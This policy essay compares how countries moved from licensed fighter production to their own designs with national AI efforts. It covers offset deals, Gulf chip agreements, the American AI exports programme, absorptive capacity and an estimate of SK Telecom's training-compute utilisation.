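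South Korea's licensed fighter was also an F-16. Of the 120 aircraft it ordered in 1991, 12 came complete, Korean workers assembled 36 from kits, and Korean factories made 72 with many American parts. Korea Aerospace Industries then developed the T-50, a supersonic trainer, with Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer. A trainer is easier to design than a front-line fighter, so the company could practise before attempting one, the KF-21. That fighter has a Korean radar but an American-designed engine. Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues call South Korea's arms industry an "exemplary evolution" from foreign supply through licensed production to a high level of self-reliance.

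India's Su-30MKI has the most detailed record of the four, because government auditors examined it. In December 2000 the state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL) agreed to make 140 of these Russian fighters. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Defence Public Sector Undertakings* (2014) describes four planned phases. HAL would begin by testing finished aircraft from Russia, then assemble large sections, then make everything except the fuselage, and finally build the airframe from raw materials. It was to make 114 of the 140 this last way, which the auditors call "fully indigenised".

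In 2006 the defence ministry brought the final deliveries forward by three years because the air force was running short of combat aircraft. This meant importing more and making less, and the planned number of fully indigenised aircraft fell from 114 to 60. By 2012–13, HAL had made eight of the 36 due by then. Russia had sent the licence documents an average of 30 months late and then sent 26,140 amendments to the drawings. HAL paid the Russian exporter to do HAL's share of the work on 20 aircraft.

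Even the term "fully indigenised" was an overstatement, because the technology transfer excluded raw materials and semi-finished articles. A Su-30MKI that HAL made from raw materials cost 418 crore rupees (4.18 billion) in 2014–15, 55% more than an imported one, according to an official report quoted by The Hindu. HAL also needed two to three times as many working hours as the Russians.

India's own fighter, the Tejas, didn't grow out of this programme. Work on it began in the 1980s, and an audit plan for the project, the *Audit Design Matrix* from the Regional Training Institute, Jammu, refers to a government sanction of June 1993. The Tejas first flew in January 2001, the same month the ministry approved production of the Su-30MKI. Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it still wasn't fully operational. It flies with an American engine because India's Kaveri engine was not good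 enough. By March 2010 the Kaveri's development cost had risen 642% above the first estimate, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 16 of 2010-11 (Air Force and Navy)*.

In 1996 China bought a licence to make 200 Su-27s. Its factory in Shenyang assembled about half of them from Russian kits and then stopped taking the kits. It went on to make the J-11B, which kept the basic Su-27 airframe but had a Chinese radar and Chinese weapons, and Russia complained that China had copied the aircraft. Engines took longer. Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues report that the versions of China's main fighters delivered from 2019 and 2020, more than 20 years after the licence, have Chinese engines where earlier versions had Russian ones.

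### What separated the countries that moved up

Repeated programmes helped, but they don't explain the difference between Japan and India. The Office of Technology Assessment lists nine types of American aircraft that Japan made under licence, from simple helicopters to the F-15. India also had repeated programmes. HAL made MiG-21s under licence long before the Su-30MKI, and later orders brought its contracted total of Su-30MKIs to 222.

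A clearer difference is who controlled the design changes. Mitsubishi decided how to alter the F-16's wing, then had to test the result and correct its own mistakes. HAL spent years incorporating changes that Russian engineers had made for reasons it may not have known. India chose some of the avionics and replaced some Russian components with Indian ones, so its engineers weren't just copying. But they had far less responsibility for the aircraft as a whole.

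Japan also had more capable suppliers. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1992) identified 40 Japanese companies that worked on the F-15, and 18 of them also worked on Boeing or Douglas airliners. In ten cases, a company made corresponding items for both the fighter and the airliners, such as landing gear or brake components. GAO warns that no single cause explains the airliner contracts, since Japanese financing and informal understandings about business also played a part.

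In *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), Richard Samuels argues that this overlap was deliberate. Japanese officials saw technology as a matter of national security and encouraged companies to share what they learned from foreign licences between military and civilian work. In 2020, arms made up only 13% of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' sales but 95% of HAL's. HAL also had trouble finding Indian suppliers. Its Advanced Light Helicopter is an Indian design, and the plan was for 50% of the value of its materials to be Indian, but an audit quoted by The Hindu found that about 90% came from abroad.

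Test facilities probably mattered too, though the evidence is thinner. Japan tested the F-2's structure at a government laboratory and built six prototypes. India had to send the Kaveri to Russia for high-altitude tests. Engineers who depend on a foreign laboratory can run fewer tests and wait longer to find out why something failed.

A high price for local production is weak evidence that a country is learning, because Japan and India both paid more than an import would have cost, yet India learned less about design. Making certain items under licence cost Japan two to three times as much as buying them, according to GAO's *U.S. Military Coproduction Programs Assist Japan in Developing Its Civil Aircraft Industry*, and Japan accepted this as an investment in future capability. India paid a smaller premium for the Su-30MKI.

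We can't establish what caused the difference from four histories, especially when we already know how they turned out. Japan and South Korea had strong civilian industries and an ally that shared a good deal of technology. China had enormous state companies and was willing to go beyond the terms of its licence.

### India's missiles and Taiwan's fighter

India's missiles are harder to explain. India designed its own land-attack missiles and, with some Russian help, its own nuclear-powered submarines. According to Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, these give its nuclear forces a high level of autonomy. The same government and universities worked on these weapons and on the Tejas fighter. If long practice with licensed production were necessary, India should have done better with fighters than with nuclear missiles.

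One likely reason is that nobody would sell India the missiles, so the armed forces had to wait for the Indian versions and accept their early faults. By contrast, the air force could buy another Russian or French fighter whenever the Tejas was late, and the army bought only 124 of India's delayed Arjun tanks before it went back to Russian T-90s. A committed customer may therefore matter as much as anything that happens in the factory.

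Taiwan also has little current licensed production but a high share of local designs, the third highest in SIPRI's ranking after China's and Japan's. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that Taiwan developed its own fighter because the United States refused to sell it sophisticated aircraft. But Taiwan had earlier made American F-5s under licence, and American companies helped with the new fighter, so it didn't skip the early steps altogether.

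Across the 11 countries in the ranking, the shares of licensed production and local design have a correlation of about −0.5. This correlation could arise even if licences don't hold countries back, because the two shares are parts of the same total and a country that has learned to design its own weapons needs fewer licences. A country with a large share of licensed production may still be learning or may have stopped, and a single year's figures aren't enough to determine which.

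### The ladder in AI

| Step for aircraft | Equivalent in AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain imports | Rent a foreign model or cloud service | Abu Dhabi's agreements with OpenAI |
| Assemble kits | Install foreign accelerators and run an open-weight model unchanged | A ministry running Llama on its own servers |
| Make simple parts | Fine-tune the model on local data | Probably Rakuten AI 3.0 |
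| Make most parts | Continue pre-training a foreign model on a large new corpus | Upstage's 2023 SOLAR |
| Modify the design | Train new weights with a borrowed architecture | Upstage's Solar Open 100B |
| Design anew with imported subsystems | Design the model and train it on imported accelerators | Motif 3, though parts of its design come from DeepSeek |
| Design the subsystems too | Train on accelerators designed and made at home | China comes closest, if its memory is really domestic |

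The steps are ordered by how much a country has to know, but a developer can skip some. A university can train a small model from scratch without first adapting a foreign one, though this shows less capability than training a large model would, just as building a trainer aircraft shows less than building a fighter.

A country can also be at different steps for different parts of the supply chain, as South Korea is for memory and accelerators. If "made at home" means every critical part, no country belongs in the last row of the table, because even the United States relies on Taiwan for chip fabrication.

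The difference between Japan and India suggests two questions to ask about an AI project. The first is whether the same team will train another large model, because much of what a team learns from failed runs is never written down. Upstage trained another within about eight months, while South Korea's competition eliminated Motif after its first large entry. The second is who can change the training software and the cluster's configuration. If a foreign operator has to approve or make each change, local engineers are in much the same position as HAL's engineers were.

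For AI, supplier depth means having local firms that can prepare data, repair networks and cool dense racks of accelerators, and that preferably have other customers. The equivalent of a test facility is spare compute for small experiments. If a country books every accelerator for one prestigious run, its researchers can't first test on a small scale which design works.

HAL's working hours also have a counterpart, in how much of its accelerators' theoretical speed a team actually uses. SK Telecom's A.X K1 needed roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations and ran for 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s. At the standard 16-bit precision, an H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the utilisation was

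2 × 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 73 × 86,400)

This gives a utilisation of 21% if the run used 1,536 chips throughout, and 31% if it used 1,024. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, though that model uses all its weights for every token, which makes high utilisation easier. The figure for A.X K1 also depends on the estimate of its total operations. A rise in utilisation between two similar runs by the same team would be fairly good evidence of learning.

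### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference between aircraft and AI models is that copying a model costs almost nothing. A factory has to build every aircraft, and its workers improve as they go. By a common rule of thumb, the labour needed per aircraft falls by 20% each time total output doubles, so the 64th aircraft, after six doublings, needs about 26% of the labour that the first one needed (0.8⁶). A developer trains a large model once and then copies the file, so it learns nothing more about training by making more copies.

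This removes many of the intermediate steps between importing a system and building one at home. HAL could plan to import seven aircraft, assemble the next 27 and gradually take over more of the work, but a government can't order 140 copies of a foreign model and train a larger share of each one. The nearest equivalent is to repeat a published training recipe, first at small scale and then at larger scale, with the original developers available to answer questions. National projects could buy this help, but most contracts for finished models and data centres don't include it.

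A country that produces a weapon under license usually gets detailed instructions for making it, with limits on how many it can make and whether it can sell them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V3 gets the finished product without most of the data, failed experiments and engineering work behind it. Running a downloaded model is therefore weaker evidence of progress toward building at home than assembling a weapon from a kit, although it may be more useful. A capable team can still learn a lot from open weights because they are easier to modify than an aircraft.

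Freely available models may also weaken demand for local ones. India's air force had to pay for the Russian fighters it bought while it waited for the Tejas, but a ministry unhappy with its national model can switch to a better Chinese or American one for little more than the cost of running it. Few national AI projects have a customer as committed as India's nuclear forces were.

AI also changes much faster than weapons do. Japan planned to make 130 F-2s over 15 years, and the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that an average licensed weapon stayed in production for 12 years. HAL could still use Russian drawings that arrived 30 months late. By Epoch AI's median, a leading chip remains in use for frontier training for 3.9 years, so the same delay in delivering accelerators would take up nearly two-thirds of that time.

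Short generations give a team more chances to practise. Seventeen years passed between Japan's F-15 agreement and the F-2's first flight, while Upstage went from adapting a French model to training its own large model in about two years. But short generations also let a country fall behind more quickly. Japan designed the F-1 and modified the F-16, then bought the F-35 when it needed a more advanced fighter, and later looked for a British partner for the next one. In AI, a country could fall back like this within a year or two if it missed one generation of accelerators.

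Accelerators fit the weapons analogy much better than models do. They are physical products, factories get better at making them as output grows, and a shortage of one critical part, such as the memory Huawei needs, can hold up production. Unlike a fighter, which carries its engine, a finished model contains no part of the accelerators that trained it. A country can train a model on Nvidia's chips and later run it on another supplier's, if it rewrites enough software and can get enough chips of any kind.

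## What offset deals deliver

A government that buys fighters or accelerators abroad can require the seller to invest in the country, give work to local companies or share technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects data on these arrangements, called offsets. Its *Offsets in Defense Trade* defines them as industrial compensation that foreign governments require as a condition of buying defence goods and services. Licensed production is often part of an offset.

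### How a small payment meets a large obligation

A direct offset relates to the product being sold, as when a local factory makes parts for the fighters its government is buying. An indirect offset is anything else the seller provides, such as buying unrelated goods or investing in a local company. If a country bought an AI data centre, the seller could provide a direct offset by giving local engineers part of the installation work, or an indirect one by paying for a university laboratory. Local workers don't necessarily learn more from direct offsets, since their factory may only make simple parts.

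The buying government keeps a record of how much of the obligation the seller has met. It may count some activities at more than their cost by applying a multiplier:

credit = multiplier × actual value

Suppose a company sells a $1 billion system and owes offsets worth 30% of the price, or $300 million. The government wants training, so it gives training a multiplier of 6.

| What the seller does | Actual value | Multiplier | Credit | Planned anyway |
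|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains local engineers | $20 million | 6 | $120 million | none |
| Buys parts from local firms | $180 million | 1 | $180 million | $150 million |
| Total | $200 million | | $300 million | $150 million |

The seller has met its whole obligation, with 40% of the credit coming from $20 million of training. But the seller would have bought most of the parts without an offset, so the deal produced only $50 million of new activity, a sixth of the official total. A seller that expects to owe offsets can also raise its price to cover them, so the buyer may be paying for even that $50 million.

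Multipliers can still be sensible. A country may gain far more from $20 million spent on teaching engineers to design a radar than from $120 million of orders for seat covers, but without a multiplier the seller would have no reason to prefer the radar course. However, the multiplier usually applies to what the seller spends, so a bad course that costs $20 million gets the same credit as a good one.

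### Evidence from weapons sales

The longest official record comes from the United States. American exporters have to report offset agreements worth more than $5 million, and individual transactions for which they claim at least $250,000 in credit (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). Most of these transactions carry no multiplier, so the sixfold credit in the example is not typical. The reports are good evidence of what sellers promised and claimed, but much weaker evidence of what buyers learned, because the sellers supply the data and the reports are meant to show Congress how offsets affect the American defence industry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Outsiders also can't check everything, since the bureau withheld two annexes of its 2013 report from the public.

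In *Arms Trade and Economic Development* (2004), Brauer and Dunne collected case studies of buyer countries as different as Finland and South Africa. They concluded that purchases with offsets tend to cost more than off-the-shelf ones, create few lasting jobs and rarely bring in much new technology. The studies rely on incomplete public records, and nobody can observe the same purchase without its offset, but the disappointing results are fairly consistent across rich and poor buyers.

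India's auditors, who had better access, examined a policy that required foreign companies winning defence contracts worth more than 3 billion rupees to invest at least 30% of the value in India's defence and aerospace industry. According to Business Today (2020), the options included direct investment, free technology transfer and purchases from Indian firms. The auditors checked claims worth 27 billion rupees from 17 contracts. They also found that, across all contracts, sellers should have met obligations worth 192 billion rupees by the end of 2018. The sellers had claimed 114 billion, and the defence ministry had accepted 55 billion, less than 30% of what was due. The ministry had rejected the other claims or was still examining them.

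The result was worse for technology. The Free Press Journal reports that the auditors did not find any case of a foreign seller transferring high technology to Indian industry. When India bought 36 Rafale fighters from the French company Dassault, its defence research organisation wanted technology to help with the Kaveri, the engine that had not been good enough for the Tejas. Dassault had not confirmed that transfer by the time of the audit, according to NDTV. The company replied that it would eventually meet its obligations and that the pandemic had slowed it down.

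The lack of technology transfer may be partly due to the options sellers were given. A seller that can choose between buying parts and giving away engine know-how will usually buy parts. India also had no effective way to penalise companies that fell behind. The auditors judged that the policy's aims "remain largely unachieved" and called for better monitoring and penalties (Grevatt, 2020).

Brazil's purchase of 36 Gripen fighters from Sweden's Saab, agreed in 2014, is usually considered a success. The contract required Saab to involve Brazilian companies in developing the aircraft as well as assembling it. More than 350 Brazilian engineers and technicians went to Sweden, some for up to two years, and worked alongside Saab's staff. Many then moved to a design centre that Saab and the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer opened in São Paulo state in 2016. A Brazilian subsidiary of the Israeli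 company Elbit developed a new cockpit display, which Sweden later chose for its own Gripens.

Brazil valued these offsets at about $9 billion, more than the aircraft cost, but their value does little to explain why they worked. The visiting engineers had real design tasks and jobs to return to. Embraer was also already one of the world's largest airliner makers, so Brazil could absorb more expertise than most buyers. Even so, the Gripen still uses an American engine.

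Lockheed Martin also paid about 13% of the development cost of South Korea's T-50 trainer, so it would lose money if the aircraft failed. A seller that only has to get a training certificate signed has no such stake in the result.

### The Gulf agreements

The AI agreements between Gulf states and the United States look like offsets in reverse, because much of the promised investment goes from the buyer to the seller's country. When the UAE and the United States agreed on AI cooperation in May 2025, the UAE committed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, as part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment plan (White House (2025)). Two days earlier, Saudi Arabia had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*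 (2025). In November 2026 Qatar became the third Gulf state with such a deal.

| Country | Chips | For the local company | Investment side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Reportedly 500,000 a year | 20%, for G42 | $1.4 trillion over ten years |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 Blackwell equivalents in the November 2025 approval | All, for the state-backed company Humain | $600 billion |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | A third, for the national company QAI | Part of a $1.2 trillion economic partnership |

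Most of the Emirati and Qatari chips are for other users. In Qatar, up to 200,000 chips would go to data centres that American companies operate. G42 is building a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and will run it with American partners, but the computing is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The plans include a science park, which could house research laboratories or rented offices.

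The security terms are much more specific than any terms on skills. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists rules on physical access, remote access and checks on customers, but doesn't mention training, engineering work or the right to modify anything. ("SI" is short for Super Intelligence, the department's new term for AI.) Security rules could even hinder learning if they keep local engineers out of the machine room.

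The American export rule for the UAE could lead the Emirati government to let its leading AI company, G42, become American in order to get chips. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which provides the infrastructure for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, can do so too, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either become American companies by then or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If G42 became American, an index based on headquarters would show the UAE losing its leading AI company, even if the company's machines and engineers stayed in Abu Dhabi.

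The same rule makes some teaching easier because it allows "deemed exports" (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals) to Emiratis under certain conditions. This removes a legal obstacle but does not require any company to teach.

Companies promise more training in private contracts. Nvidia's 2025 partnership with Humain includes training for thousands of Saudi citizens and developers, and Microsoft has promised to teach AI skills to a million people in the UAE by the end of 2027. That is about one resident in eleven, so most of the courses must be about using AI. They may raise productivity a lot in offices and hospitals, but they won't produce many people who can keep a training run stable on 10,000 accelerators.

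Deliveries have been slower than the announcements. The first chips under the UAE agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after it was signed, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington, cited in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. It is unclear how many chips Humain has received. Even a full count of deliveries would measure only what the Gulf states have bought.

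### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also wants to sell complete AI systems to many more countries. Its American SI Exports Program, formerly the American AI Exports Program, invites groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, which must include hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications, and in November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments for them to choose from. The sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

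The required layers do not include local training or engineering work, though a group of companies can add them. Salesforce's package, for example, runs AI agents on the company's own cloud architecture and platform, using models from Salesforce and other companies. A ministry that buys it gets a working service quickly, and its staff would learn the useful skill of configuring agents. But the country would still be renting a foreign system, which is the first step of the ladder in the previous section.

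A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, may suit more ambitious buyers. Companies can now propose single deals that cover only the layers a customer needs. A country with a good model team could buy accelerators and networking and continue training its own models.

The first sellers were chosen only in November, so it is too early to judge what the programme delivers. Its critics expect the same problem as in the $300 million example, where the seller got credit for parts it had already planned to buy. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) similarly recommended spending public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not have delivered, and supporting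 projects that fit the importing country's own objectives. A country that wanted skills would have to make them one of those objectives, because the aims the International Trade Administration gives for the programme are American ones, including jobs in the United States and a global infrastructure built on American technology and standards.

### The case for access first

Sellers can reasonably argue that access and scale have to come before skill, because people need a large cluster to learn how to run one. South Korea's A.X K1 used at most 1,536 accelerators, and Qatar's national company could receive 100,000, about 65 times as many. A big installation also needs technicians, cooling firms and network engineers for years, and some of these workers will start their own companies. A government that spends two years negotiating over design rights may get a better contract, but for chips that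 are already halfway through their useful life for frontier training.

Japan and South Korea went from building fighters under licence to developing their own, which gives this argument some support. The Gulf states may also be getting what they most want. If Abu Dhabi's main aim is to replace oil revenue, renting out data centres to American companies could be a success even if no Emirati engineers train models there.

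But India also had access and scale, and gained much less from them. Scale makes learning possible, but the argument also depends on local people using the access, and the contract has a lot of influence over whether they do. On the Abu Dhabi campus, hyperscalers may bring their own staff and run the machines from abroad, in which case local people would gain experience only in construction, power and cooling.

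### Clauses that can be checked

A buyer that wants local engineers to gain skill can write a test of that skill into the contract. The first five clauses in the table require local engineers to do difficult work, while the last three mostly require spending, buildings or classroom training.

| Clause | How to check it | What it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Local engineers restart the cluster after a planned failure | A timed drill, with the supplier watching | Skill in operating it |
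| A local team leads the second expansion | Who signed the design and corrected the faults | Skill in building clusters |
| Local staff can change the training software and settings | The log of changes | Control, and practice in using it |
| Local researchers get a fixed share of computing time | Usage records | Experience of experiments and failed runs |
| The supplier helps a local team repeat a full training run | Checkpoints and loss logs | Skill in training models |
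| The seller trains a stated number of people | Certificates | Mostly familiarity with the product |
| The seller opens a data centre or science park | A site visit | Local capacity, but little know-how by itself |
| Either side invests a stated sum | Accounts | Depends entirely on what the money buys |

The timing of payment also matters. If the buyer in the earlier example held back 5% of the $1 billion price until local engineers passed the restart drill, $50 million of the seller's payment would depend on how well it taught them. That is two and a half times what the seller spent on training. India's offset policy created almost the opposite incentives.

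Few buyers of AI chips can currently insist on such terms. A country that wants fighter jets can make American, French and Swedish companies compete for the order, but one that wants the best accelerators has far fewer suppliers and may also need Washington's approval. It probably has more bargaining power over the rest of the system, because cloud operators, model developers and builders do compete. With 33 groups on the American list, a government can ask each of them who will run the cluster in the third year.

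## Absorptive capacity: mastering a technology well enough to improve it

Two groups of local engineers may learn very different amounts from contracts that give them the same training, computing time and difficult jobs. Brazil's engineers learned a lot from Saab partly because Embraer already knew how to design aircraft. Absorptive capacity is management researchers' term for the ability to recognise outside knowledge, master it and build on it.

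### Why it takes knowledge to learn

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a company's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. They start with individuals, citing an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood many of the concepts. A company also has to pass knowledge between its departments. An expert who reads every foreign paper is of little use if none of the other engineers can follow the explanation.

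A company's research therefore produces new findings and also helps its staff understand other people's. In the mathematical version of the model, which Cohen and Levinthal published in 1989, a company's new knowledge is

z = M + γ(θR + T)

M is the company's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the share of R that leaks out, and T is knowledge from universities and government laboratories. γ is the company's absorptive capacity, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with M. If 100 units of outside knowledge are available, a company that does 10 units of research and has a γ of 0.3 gains 40 units in all. If it cuts its research to 2 units and γ falls to 0.05, it gains only 7.

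Cohen and Levinthal used research spending as evidence of learning, which they couldn't observe directly. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more where there is more to learn and where learning is harder. The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers in 1975–77, along with a survey of laboratory managers. The study treated basic science as harder to absorb because it is less tailored to a company's needs. For each extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale, research spending was higher by 0.19% of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.08% of sales for an applied science.

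They also found that companies in chemicals and electrical equipment did more research where rivals' findings leaked more easily, although one of their three statistical methods didn't quite confirm this. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because leaks let competitors benefit from a company's research. These results fit the argument, but they only show how much managers chose to spend on research. Nobody measured how much the companies learned.

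The theory is worrying for latecomers. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which developments matter, so it sees no reason to resume, and resuming also becomes more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

The Korean start-up Motif is some evidence that lockout isn't yet severe in AI. It was founded in February 2025, and by July 2026 it had trained the best open model outside China, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). However, Motif came out of Moreh, a company that makes AI infrastructure software, so its team probably already had plenty of related knowledge.

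One skilled company doesn't give a country absorptive capacity. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) applies the idea to AI sovereignty and points out that excellent research may never reach the firms and public services that could use it. Regulators may also have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them.

### From routine operation to Korean engines

The development economist Sanjaya Lall proposed a way to grade such skills in *Technological Capabilities and Industrialization* (1992). At the basic level, a firm carries out routine work it has learned from experience. At the intermediate level, it searches for ways to adapt or duplicate a technology. At the advanced level, it does its own risky research. In AI, running a cluster according to the supplier's manual is basic, adapting a published training method to a slow network is intermediate, and inventing a better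 method is advanced.

Lall graded several activities separately, including planning an investment, running production and working with local suppliers, so a firm could be advanced in one and basic in another. Separate grades are useful for AI because a national champion may be good at training models but not know how to specify a data centre.

Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) describes how Korean firms went from using foreign designs to developing their own. Hyundai assembled Ford cars from the late 1960s, launched its own model in 1975 with Italian styling and a Japanese engine, and introduced an engine of its own design in 1991. Kim thought that firms needed intense effort as well as prior knowledge. Managers sometimes created a crisis on purpose by setting goals that the staff didn't yet know how to meet.

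South Korea's AI competition works similarly, evaluating teams about every six months and eliminating the losers. But Hyundai's engineers stayed at the company after their failures and used what they had learned. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave Korea to find money and computing power, in which case another country would benefit from its team's experience.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

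Much of what such a team knows is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* cites the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as what nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into that form, store and send to others.

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied nuclear weapons design, where secrecy and physics seem to matter more than craft. They recount in The Independent that before the Los Alamos laboratory opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In their academic article, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented"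 if design work stopped and no new generation learned it.

The United States later experienced this on a small scale when it had trouble reproducing Fogbank, a material in its own warheads, because there were few records and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no nuclear weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified information. They produced a credible design, but only on paper. The two cases are compatible if explicit knowledge is enough for a plausible design and tacit knowledge matters most in making it work. Similarly, a good graduate student can describe how DeepSeek trained its V3 model, but may have no idea what to do when 40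 of 1,500 accelerators start running slowly.

### Why China had not caught up, according to Gilli and Gilli

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, use absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge to explain why advanced weapons have become so hard to copy. Their argument has six steps:

1. Copying is cheaper and faster than inventing only if the copier can easily acquire the necessary skills and the inventor's know-how spreads quickly.
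2. Weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 has 5.6 million.
3. More components create more ways for them to interfere with one another, so a copier has to master more fields and make fewer mistakes. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the stealth.
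4. The skills are now specific to weapons. Rolls-Royce went from cars to reliable aircraft engines within a year in the First World War, but civilian factories can no longer switch like this.
5. Much of the know-how is tacit and spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector can pass on only a fraction of it.
6. Latecomers have therefore lost most of the advantage they once had.

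Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at similar rates, with 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots landing. China had much better access to foreign technology, through joint ventures, purchases and cyber espionage, yet its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 after 20 years of work.

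They also rate Japan's F-2 lower than GAO did, quoting another scholar's view that it was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. If so, a country can progress successfully through licensed production and still end up with an aircraft that is worse value than the one it could have bought.

The comparison between Germany and China is weaker than it looks, because the countries differed in industrial capability as well as in the complexity of the technology. Germany had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies in 1906. When China started on its stealth fighter in the 1990s, it could produce only old Soviet designs. China would probably have taken much longer than Germany even if aircraft had stayed simple.

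The fourth step also has an exception, because a country can sometimes make up for a missing skill by importing a machine. The Soviet Union obtained information about America's quiet submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to make them. It later bought suitable machines from Japan's Toshiba.

Critics soon challenged the article, and the debate continued in the same journal with *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). One difficulty is that an inferior copy can still be very useful. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology, although it agrees that advanced technology is hard to copy. Gilli and Gilli ask whether China can equal the best American aircraft, but a defence planner in Taiwan may care more about how many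 good aircraft China has.

China's aircraft have also improved since the article came out. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli named engines, stealth and aerospace software as areas where China lagged. Its newer fighters have Chinese engines, and two new tailless combat aircraft appeared in flight in December 2024. Outsiders can't measure how stealthy or reliable these aircraft are. The engines took more than 20 years, which supports the claim that copying is slow, but the record so far doesn't support the idea that complexity keeps latecomers out for good.

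China's AI record is harder to reconcile with the argument. Chinese companies make the best open models, and foreign developers now copy their methods. But several of the six steps don't fit AI models. The skills are commercial, so an engineer can learn them at an ordinary technology company. Developers also publish papers, code and finished weights, which make much of the know-how explicit. Motif needed fewer than 30 people, while the F-35 took 6,000 engineers.

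Accelerators fit the argument much better because they depend on extreme precision and specialised suppliers. Huawei's trouble with memory is what Gilli and Gilli would expect. Their argument may also apply more to models at the very frontier, because companies publish much less about how they train those models.

### Signs that a team has mastered AI training

Test scores are a poor measure of absorptive capacity because a team can raise them with borrowed weights or distillation. The signs in the table reflect this capacity more directly, though each can mislead.

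| Sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Completes a large training run unaided | The supplier's engineers may have helped |
| Gets close to the best known efficiency | Results vary with the chip, the model and the counting method |
| Finds and fixes the cause of a training failure | Teams choose which failures to publish |
| Moves its training to a second type of chip | The chip's maker may do most of the work |
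| Improves its second model more than the extra inputs explain | The gain may come from foreign data or methods |
| Employs people who have run large training before | They can leave |
| Develops methods that foreign laboratories adopt | Adoption may take a year or more to show |

SK Telecom is a good test case because it has published detailed reports on two of its models. It trained the first, A.X K1, in a project of about four months. The second, A.X K2, is a larger successor with 688 billion weights.

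### How efficiently A.X K1 used its chips

The earlier estimate put A.X K1's utilisation at 21% to 31% of the 16-bit peak, depending on the number of chips. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) rules out the upper end, because the company expanded the cluster from 1,024 to 1,536 chips "after several days" of a run that lasted about 73 days. The three training stages also total 9.26 trillion tokens, slightly below the rounded figure of 10 trillion.

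If we assume that the expansion came after a week, the calculation is

operations = 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (9.26 × 10¹²) = 1.83 × 10²⁴

chip-seconds = (7 × 1,024 + 66 × 1,536) × 86,400 = 9.38 × 10⁹

operations per chip per second = 1.96 × 10¹⁴

An H200's 16-bit peak is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the utilisation was 20%. With the full 10 trillion tokens it would be 21%. SK Telecom did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak, and utilisation measured against that peak was 10%. The 16-bit figure is better for comparisons with older models, and the 8-bit figure is better for seeing how much of the chip's potential speed went unused.

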